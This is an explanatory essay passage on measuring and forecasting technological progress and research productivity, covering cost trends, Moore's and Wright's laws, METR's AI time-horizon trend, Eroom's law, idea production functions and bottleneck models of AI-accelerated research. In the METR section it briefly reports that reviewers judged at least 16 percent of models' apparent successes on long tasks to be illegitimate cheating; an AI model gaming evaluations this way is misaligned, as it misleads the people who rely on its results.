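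These rates are predictions from patent data, so the extremes should be read with some caution. Domains with more patents did not improve much faster than domains with fewer, possibly because hard problems attract more inventors. Even so, this result does not support the idea that a field's rate of improvement rises in proportion to the amount of inventing done in it.

### How well the trends forecast

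Farmer and Lafond tested their trends by using earlier costs to forecast later ones that were already known. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, calculated the average yearly change in log cost, and extended it for up to 20 years. They then compared the forecast with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from n yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of a single year's shock, is

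(n − 1)/(n − 3) × (h + h²/n)

The h inside the brackets accounts for shocks during the forecast period, and the h²/n accounts for slight error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the expected squared error is 60, so the typical error is almost eight times the size of a typical yearly shock. With 33 yearly changes, it is less than four times that size.

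Squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model described the errors well. Technologies that improved faster had larger yearly shocks, which made them less predictable. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

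Forecasts of solar module costs are very uncertain, even with a long record. A watt of capacity cost $0.82 in 2013, and the trend pointed to about $0.15 in 2030. The 95 percent range, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's formula, runs from $0.02 to more than $1, and they put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. Even the middle two-thirds of the forecast corresponds to halving times from about 4 to 18 years. If AI cut the halving time of solar costs in half, distinguishing the change from luck could therefore take well over a decade.

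Some trends have slowed sharply. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to about $1,200 in 2015 as laboratories switched to new machines, halving every eight months or so. It then took until 2022 to fall to about $500, a halving time of roughly five years. Processor clock speeds almost stopped rising around 2005 because faster chips would have overheated, although manufacturers continued to fit more transistors on each chip. Raw materials can also limit how far costs can fall. Building a coal-fired power station became much cheaper during the twentieth century, but its operators still have to buy coal.

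Trends can also speed up. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a fair approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

This makes "a century's progress at the past rate" an odd baseline for the fastest-improving technologies. If transistor costs kept halving every 17 months for a century, they would fall by a factor of about 2 × 10^21. Physical limits would almost certainly end the trend long before then, with or without AI.

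### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a different pattern, in which the cost of an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright was writing about improvements in how a fixed design is manufactured, but others have since applied his law to all kinds of products. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cites Ford's Model T as an example whose cost followed the law quite well.

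If c is the cost of one unit, t the time in years and Q the total number of units ever made, the two laws are

Moore: c = a × e^(−rt)

Wright: c = b × Q^(−w)

Here a and b are constants, r is the yearly rate of improvement, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Now suppose that production grows exponentially at a rate s. The running total then grows at the same rate, for the reason that the stock and flow of papers do, so Q = Q₀ × e^(st). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

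c = b × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wst)

This is Moore's law with r = w × s. For example, if cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of total production (w is about 0.32), and total production doubles every two years, then cost falls by 20 percent every two years and halves about every six. The cost data would fit both laws perfectly, Moore's when plotted against the date and Wright's when plotted against total production.

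Past data therefore give little indication of whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts better. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues compared several such formulas on nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's was not far behind, according to their summary as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

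Moore's law and Wright's law have different implications for whether progress can accelerate. Taken literally, Moore's law rules out an acceleration, because cost depends only on the date. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up progress treat the law as the result of research that happened to grow steadily, so more research would raise r, the rate of improvement. Under Wright's law, r equals w × s, so unless AI changes w, improving ten times as fast requires production to grow ten times as fast.

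Suppose a product's cumulative output grows by 5 percent a year and its unit cost falls by 20 percent each time that output doubles. Over a century, cumulative output would grow 131-fold and unit cost would fall to about a fifth. To reach the same cost in ten years, cumulative output would have to grow by 63 percent a year. Manufacturers would need to make ten times as many units a year almost at once, and about 1,300 times as many as today by the end of the decade. Speeding up thinking with software would not be enough, because this growth also requires factories, materials and buyers.

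How tight this limit is depends on why Wright's law holds. If people learn mainly by making things, production is the bottleneck. But some of the correlation may arise because research lowers prices and lower prices raise sales. In that case, AI could reduce costs without waiting for more production. It might also raise w by learning more from each unit, for instance by analysing every fault on a production line. The limit is weakest for software, because another copy costs almost nothing to make. For batteries or reactors, it would be rash to assume that design work alone can replace factory experience.

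### The length of tasks that AI can complete

AI itself now has a widely watched performance trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

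log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it is about four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage. It does not measure how long the model can work alone or how fast it works, so a doubled horizon does not mean twice as much research per day.

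In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. The latest estimate is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues dated November 20, 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

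The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. This bias remains untested.

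Long tasks are the main difficulty. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Models had also begun to solve most of the set, which left few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. Cheating is another problem. Reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

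Doublings in the length of tasks that AI can complete do not all represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with the time people needed. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Transistor counts do not have this problem, because a transistor is the same unit at any point on the curve.

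The trend also describes work that a computer can check. Developers can train models intensively on such work by rewarding correct answers. The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

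In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the trend with data on the work that OpenAI's models do inside the company. He estimated that METR's method would give the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. The exact ratio is doubtful because Naam had to convert scores from another index into METR's units and the two sets of tasks differ. But a gap in that direction is plausible, since METR's follow-up work found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

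A constant gap between tests and real work would not change the doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, but if he is right, the 3.6-month doubling time applies to well-specified tasks and overstates how quickly AI is improving at research.

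## The research effort behind each further advance

A performance record shows how fast a technology improved but not how much work the improvement took. Research productivity combines the two by dividing percentage growth by research effort.

Effort is the harder of the two to measure. The most influential estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker in the same year to get the number of researchers the budget could hire. Suppose a company's research budget grows from $100 million to $400 million while the skilled wage rises from $50,000 to $100,000. Spending has quadrupled, but effort has only doubled, from 2,000 researchers to 4,000.

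### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The table gives the main results. The halving times are calculated from the yearly falls that Bloom and colleagues report. The growth of research effort in the whole economy is taken from *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about the dispute over their paper.

| Field | Growth in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity | Halving time |
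|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% | 7 years |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.3% | 9 years |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 6.1% | 11 years |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.4% | 20 years |
| Breast cancer | 6-fold | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Heart disease | 5-fold | 3.7% | 19 years |
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | 0.6% | over 100 years |
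| US economy, since the 1930s | about 20-fold | 5.1% | 14 years |

The 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips depends on whose spending counts as chip research. The fall is 8-fold with a narrow definition and 26-fold with a broad one. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, partly because Intel was only three years old in 1971 and had a tiny research budget. Nintil, a blog that examined these variations, suggested that some companies may have become worse at research while ideas got no harder to find. That could explain part of the fall. But when Bloom and colleagues measured output by productivity growth in the semiconductor industry instead, they still found falls of 5-fold to 13-fold.

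Crop yields did not grow at a constant rate. Research productivity for corn fell 52-fold while effort rose only 23-fold, so yield growth must have more than halved. Cotton yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. The figures in the table count only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on crop protection, such as pesticides, the fall for corn shrank from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year.

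"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research output as the extra life expectancy gained each year from falling death rates for a disease. Spending figures for individual diseases were not available, so it uses the number of papers in PubMed as a proxy for effort. Research productivity for all cancers rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, ending 2006 close to its 1975 level. When only papers reporting clinical trials are counted, productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year for all cancers and 10.1 percent a year for breast cancer. These are the weakest of the paper's estimates, because the number of trial reports also depends on publishing habits, and deaths from cancer and heart disease also depend on how many people smoke.

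For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as growth in total factor productivity. They concluded that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

The wage adjustment changes the size of the decline in research productivity but does not create it. A higher wage can mean a better researcher as well as a more expensive one, so adjusting for wages could affect the results. Bloom and colleagues checked this with US census data on manufacturing companies. Research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year when they measured effort by adjusted spending, and by 6.0 percent when they counted scientists.

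A related objection is that researchers also need equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 depended on research labour and research capital, such as laboratories and instruments. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.7 to 0.8. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. They concluded that ideas had not become harder to find, but that researchers had too little capital to find them. If they are right, hiring more researchers without buying more instruments would reduce research productivity even in a field with many undiscovered ideas.

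### Eroom's law

Drug development has one of the longest records of rising costs. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. They named the pattern Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Over sixty years, that rate amounts to a hundredfold fall, a figure Scannell also gives in a later essay for the OECD.

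Over the same period, many steps in drug discovery became far cheaper. Chemists learned to make and screen compounds in enormous numbers, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing. These savings should have made drugs cheaper to find, so Scannell and colleagues looked for forces strong enough to outweigh them. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, their paper has lessons for research well beyond medicine.

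They proposed four main causes. A new drug has to improve on every older one, many of which are effective and now sell as cheap generics. Regulators add safety requirements after each scandal and rarely remove them. Companies racing to be first tend to add staff and money without asking whether these help. The industry also overestimated how well basic biology and mass screening would pick out compounds that work in patients.

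Scannell has since concentrated on this last problem. According to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*, he studies how well the tests used before human trials predict a drug's effects in people, which may be the industry's main bottleneck. If a drug's effect on mice poorly predicts its effect on patients, screening a thousand times as many compounds in mice mostly finds more drugs that work only in mice.

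In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) express research productivity as the product of four numbers, which measure how well scientists choose questions, generate ideas, design candidates or experiments, and test them. If drug designers became ten times more productive while the industry's overall productivity fell a hundredfold, the combined productivity of the other stages must have fallen a thousandfold. The formula shows why a large improvement in one stage need not raise overall productivity, but it doesn't identify which stages declined.

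The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that approvals per dollar had risen modestly since then, and that one likely reason was better genetic evidence about which drugs to pursue. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) analyses the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It treats the recent improvement as temporary, however, and puts the cost of each novel drug above $3.5 billion. Approvals are also a crude measure of output because a drug that cures a common disease counts the same as one that slightly helps a few hundred people.

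### Rating Nobel-winning discoveries

None of these measures covers basic science, where the output has no price or yield. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, instead surveyed scientists at leading universities for *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, a 2018 article in The Atlantic. They showed each scientist pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field, asked which was more important, and scored each decade by how often its discoveries were chosen.

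In physics, 93 scientists compared 1,370 pairs of discoveries. They rated those from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed general relativity and quantum mechanics, above most later ones. In chemistry and in medicine, later discoveries did slightly better than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, even though the world was putting vastly more money and effort into it.

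The survey is interesting but weak evidence. Each Nobel Prize goes to one or a few discoveries a year, however many deserve it. If a field began to make ten times as many great discoveries, nearly all of them would go without a prize and never enter the survey. Older work has also had longer to become a foundation for later work, and physicists may rate quantum mechanics highly because they meet it in their first textbooks. Collison and Nielsen left out the 1990s and later because too few discoveries from those years had won prizes. The comparisons show which of two discoveries scientists consider more important, but not by how much, so the scores cannot be turned into a growth rate.

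### The idea production function

Economists summarise the relationship between effort and discovery in an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas, which in practice means the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much is added each year. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, as when a better microscope helps with the next finding. If φ is negative, they make new ones harder, because researchers have already found the easy things. Generic drugs are an example, since each success raises the standard the next drug has to beat. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel out.

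The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much research speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. It is usually assumed to be lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a conservative value of 0.75, at which a hundred times the effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold.

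Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology:

g = θ × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

Suppose φ is less than 1. As technology improves, the bottom of the fraction grows, so g falls unless R grows too. To keep g constant, the top and bottom must grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of effort = (1 − φ) / λ × growth rate of technology

Steady exponential progress therefore needs exponentially growing effort. The exception is φ = 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, where a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever.

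Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. Their estimates then imply that 1 − φ is roughly 3 for the US economy, so φ is about −2. Each time technology doubles, research effort must rise eightfold (2 to the power 3) to keep the growth rate constant. If effort stopped growing when technology was improving by 1.5 percent a year, the next doubling would take about 156 years instead of 46, and the one after that would take eight times as long.

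For chips, 1 − φ is only about 0.2, so each doubling of density requires just 15 percent more effort than the last. Research productivity still falls faster for chips than for the whole economy, as the table shows, because chip density doubles every two years and the small increases in difficulty add up quickly. A fast yearly fall in research productivity can therefore be a sign of rapid progress in a field.

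These values depend on λ because long-run growth rates determine only the ratio (1 − φ)/λ. If λ is 0.75, the same ratio of 3 gives a φ of −1.25. Crowding would then explain part of the 18-fold fall for chips. With 18 times as many researchers, it would cut each one's output by about half, and harder ideas would account for the remaining ninefold fall.

Crowding can mean less suitable recruits as well as duplicated work. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which research productivity falls because people with less talent for research increasingly move into it. This decline would end once the research workforce stopped growing as a share of all workers. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for forecasters who put AI systems into the equation as researchers.

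### Whether ideas add or multiply

The definition of research productivity assumes that an idea improves technology by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, showed that changing this assumption can reverse the measured trend. Measured in transistors added per year, the number of transistors on a chip was growing over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

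Both statements are true, and the idea production function can describe both. With φ at about 0.8, past discoveries help new ones, so each researcher adds more transistors every year, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measured percentage gains for crop yields, although yields rose along roughly straight lines, but absolute gains for life expectancy because it seemed to rise along a straight line. Because they chose the absolute measure to fit the past trend, the output of medical research looks roughly constant almost by construction, so any growth in effort appears as falling productivity. The exact size of a fall in productivity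 is therefore hard to interpret in a field without a natural unit.

The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that the whole economy has the same problem. He found that total factor productivity in the United States and other rich countries has grown by roughly constant amounts for decades at a time, rather than by constant percentages. In his account, new ideas add to existing technology rather than multiply it. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over short periods. If productivity grows by 1.25 percent a year for 50 years, a straight line between the same endpoints stays within about 5 percent of the exponential curve.

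Over a century, additive growth reaches 2.25 times the starting level instead of 3.5 times. If Philippon is right, a century of progress at the past rate amounts to less than most forecasts assume.

Even if growth is additive, so that the economy gains the same amount of productivity each year, a twentyfold rise in research effort means that each researcher adds a twentieth as much as before. That implies a negative φ or heavy losses from crowding. Bloom and colleagues make a similar point about measurement errors in general. Research effort has been doubling every 10 to 15 years, so a different measure of output would show constant research productivity only if its growth rate had doubled just as often. Chips meet this condition when measured in transistors added per year, but few other things do.

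### Mature fields and new ones

Every technology in the case studies was already established when the data began. Guzey and colleagues point out that economists working a century or two earlier would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes. They might have found each one getting harder to improve and missed the transistor. If new fields keep replacing exhausted ones, research productivity could fall in each field but stay constant overall.

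Data on companies partly test this, because a company can drop an old product and invent a new one. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 publicly traded American companies over three decades. Research effort rose 3.8-fold, while research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Their figures for the whole economy should also include the contribution of new fields, if total factor productivity captures it. Guzey and colleagues think total factor productivity is a very poor measure of innovation, and it responds to much else, including regulation and competition.

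Fort and colleagues avoid the problem by counting patents. They linked US patents to census records for all private companies with employees, and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, but fell among publicly traded companies. The difference reflects a shift to new fields. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, dropped from 73 percent to 12 percent. By the 2010s, companies in information, management and professional services held 66 percent. Studies limited to manufacturers or large listed companies therefore miss much of what replaced the older fields.

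Fort and colleagues also estimated how a company's patents respond when its research spending changes. In the late 1970s, 10 percent more spending went with about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.8 percent more. These correlations within companies do not prove that the spending caused the patents. Patents are also only one kind of idea, and companies sometimes file them to block competitors. But Fort and colleagues found that the link between patents and company growth held steady, whereas it should have weakened if patents had become mostly worthless. They take the rising response to spending as indirect evidence against Philippon's additive growth as well.

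Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion from a different measure. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimated that the revenue from an additional dollar of research capital had doubled since the 1970s. Companies also spent more on research. If research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, they argue, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets.

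Ando and colleagues argue that research can earn companies more without making the economy grow faster because innovations now become obsolete sooner. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, came out in 1979 and lost its lead soon after Lotus released a better one in 1983. Lotus gained a great deal, but much of that gain came at VisiCalc's expense, and the economy gained only the improvement over VisiCalc. Companies' returns from research can therefore rise even while research productivity falls across the economy.

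*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity, and they do not all follow the same trend. Recent evidence suggests that patents per dollar are stable or rising, but economic growth per researcher has fallen by a large amount, and none of the newer studies overturns that finding.

Asterisk's explanation is that ideas have become harder to sell. The essay cites evidence that less productive American companies have been gaining market share from more productive ones, so good inventions spread more slowly. It also reports that the stock market values the average patent less than it used to, even though breakthroughs per dollar have increased. If that is the main cause, AI could multiply the number of useful inventions but raise economic growth by much less, because companies would still have to adopt them.

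## Models of how far extra researchers can speed research up

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to turn a forecast of research effort into a forecast of technology. They start with human research effort growing by about 4 percent a year and AI research effort growing at least 25-fold a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. The 25-fold figure combines a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability with a 2.5-fold yearly rise in the computing power available to run it.

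While AI does only a small share of the world's research, this growth adds little to the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. From then on, total effort grows almost as fast as AI effort. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electrical power stops developers from training larger models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, compared with a hundred-trillion-fold in their aggressive scenario.

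They calculate that a century in a decade requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for physical experiments and equipment. The conservative scenario exceeds even that 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of a thousand. (One passage of the paper gives the conservative increase as ten-billion-fold, but the figures in its own table multiply out to ten million.)

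### Packing a century of research into ten years

The 600-fold figure is easy to check. Dividing both sides of the idea production function by A^φ puts technology on one side and effort on the other:

A^(−φ) × dA/dt = θ × R^λ

Added up over time, the left side depends only on where technology starts and where it ends. The right side must therefore reach the same total whether the journey takes a hundred years or ten:

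total of R^λ over ten fast years = total of R^λ over a hundred ordinary years

The exponent φ cancels out. A low φ makes each advance harder than the last, but researchers would meet the same difficulties on the ordinary path, so the effort of the ordinary century already includes the work of overcoming them. This calculation therefore does not depend on whether ideas are getting harder to find, a question that takes up much of the economic literature.

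Suppose λ is 1, so researchers never get in each other's way. A century of effort growing by 4 percent a year amounts to about 1,260 years of work at today's level. Fitting that into ten years takes an average of 126 times today's effort. If effort starts at today's level and grows by a steady percentage, it has to nearly double every year and end the decade about 850 times higher. A lower λ raises the requirement, because the fast decade has far more people or AI systems working at the same time.

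| λ | Rise needed if effort jumps at once and stays there | Rise needed by the end of the decade if effort grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126-fold | about 850-fold |
| 0.75 | 240-fold | about 2,600-fold |
| 0.5 | 970-fold | about 25,000-fold |

The notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* use a λ of 0.75 and a value of 2.4 for 1 − φ. Their 620-fold increase in research effort combines a 21.5-fold jump on the first day, enough to make technology grow ten times as fast immediately, with growth of 40 percent a year after that. With compounding, ten times the pace of 4 percent growth is 48 percent a year, which raises the total to about 1,090-fold. Without the initial jump, the total is 2,600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also report that effort growing by about 100 percent a year would be enough, but with their parameters that yields only about 82 years of progress.

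These corrections don't undermine their forecast. If AI effort rises ten-million-fold, a century of progress fits into the decade for any λ above about 0.27, and they cite evidence that λ is above 0.5. It could be closer to 1 for AI, because Ekerdt and Wu attribute around half of the apparent crowding among human researchers to less able recruits, a problem that copies of an AI model would not have. But copies of one model might duplicate each other's ideas more than people do. Either way, rather than dispute λ, critics of the forecast would do better to question whether a ten-million-fold rise in thinking amounts to anything like a ten-million-fold rise in research.

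### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met a similar problem when they began to split calculations among many processors. Some steps could not be split, and these came to dominate the running time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the result. If a fraction p of the original time goes on steps that become s times faster, then

speed-up factor = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

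However large s becomes, the speed-up factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, give an everyday example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

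By the same arithmetic, AI can make a research project ten times faster only if more than 90 percent of the time goes on steps that AI can speed up. If that share is 95 percent, those steps would have to run 19 times faster.

Amdahl's law fits a project with a fixed sequence of steps better than it fits research as a whole, because scientists can change the steps. For example, a chemist who can calculate whether two compounds will react may not need to mix them.

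### How easily thinking replaces experiments

Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let C be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimentation, both measured relative to today, and give them equal shares. Research output is then

Y = (½ × C^r + ½ × E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C times E.) The table shows what happens when thinking increases and the number of experiments stays the same.

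| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times more thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |

A value of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a project that is half experiments. The highest value, 2.58, is one published estimate for AI companies, whose experiments run on computers.

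The speedup has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its tenfold allowance on a model with an elasticity of exactly 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a share of 70 percent, because wages make up about that share of American research spending, and hold everything physical constant. On those assumptions, the 2,600-fold rise in research effort requires about 74,000 times as much thinking, which is more than their allowance but well within the conservative scenario. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of four stages of research, and their formula has no ceiling either.

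If the elasticity is even a little below 1, extra thinking can raise effective research effort only up to a limit. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research labour and research equipment. With the same 70 percent share, unlimited thinking would then raise effective research effort by a factor of 17 to 120. Even if AI reached that limit on the first day and stayed there for ten years, the decade would bring only about 42 to 84 years of progress. Going from a millionfold to a billionfold increase in thinking would add almost nothing.

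Enough equipment to run ten times as many experiments would raise the ceiling tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.75, that would allow a century of progress in a decade if the expansion came early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rush of investment in laboratories, with people and later robots running more experiments in parallel, so their forecast depends partly on this capacity being built. An elasticity estimated from human researchers also may not hold when the ratio of thinking to equipment is thousands of times higher.

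### What share of the work AI can do

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks instead of two inputs. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and a laboratory spends its budget where the money helps most. Jones uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks as his main example and assumes that a third of the budget goes on machines, close to the figure in official statistics.

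If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory no longer needs to spend money on those tasks and can hire more people for the others. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, Jones's limit rises to 4, and if it takes over 90 percent of them, to 225.

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however well it does them. If it took over 60 percent, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 percent, about ten times. Beyond the halfway point, taking over more tasks therefore helps far more than doing the same tasks better. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that telescopes, centrifuges and other laboratory equipment improve along with the software. If AI could improve only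 half of the machine tasks and took over no human ones, even an infinitely intelligent AI would speed up progress by only 44 percent.

The elasticity of 0.5 is Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor's estimate for the median field among the hundreds they studied. They estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so it describes how strong and weak colleagues combine. It may be weak evidence about whether a better theory can stand in for an experiment.

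Jones also makes a simpler argument from past tools. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by similarly huge margins, and they too had only a modest effect on the overall pace of research. These examples are good evidence that perfecting a few tasks leaves the rest as bottlenecks. They are weaker evidence about an AI that could do nearly all research tasks, and Jones's own model predicts enormous gains in that case.

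### Searching in rounds

None of these formulas includes the order in which experiments have to happen. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium, and she can test several compounds at once by mixing them. With one test per round, she can find the right compound in ten rounds by testing half of the compounds, keeping whichever half contains the right one, and repeating.

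With 31 tests per round, she can divide the compounds into 32 groups and test all but the last, which must contain the answer if the others fail. That leaves 32 compounds, and a second round settles it. Her throughput is 31 times higher, but she finishes only five times sooner. To finish in one round this way she would need 1,023 tests. With m tests per round and N candidates, the number of rounds is

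ln N / ln(m + 1), rounded up

so each further saving of time takes a much larger increase in throughput.

This assumes that each compound goes into only one mixture per round. If the chemist has enough of each compound for several mixtures, she can number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten mixtures in the same round, and each result gives one digit of the right compound's number. This takes no more tests than the slow method and a tenth of the time.

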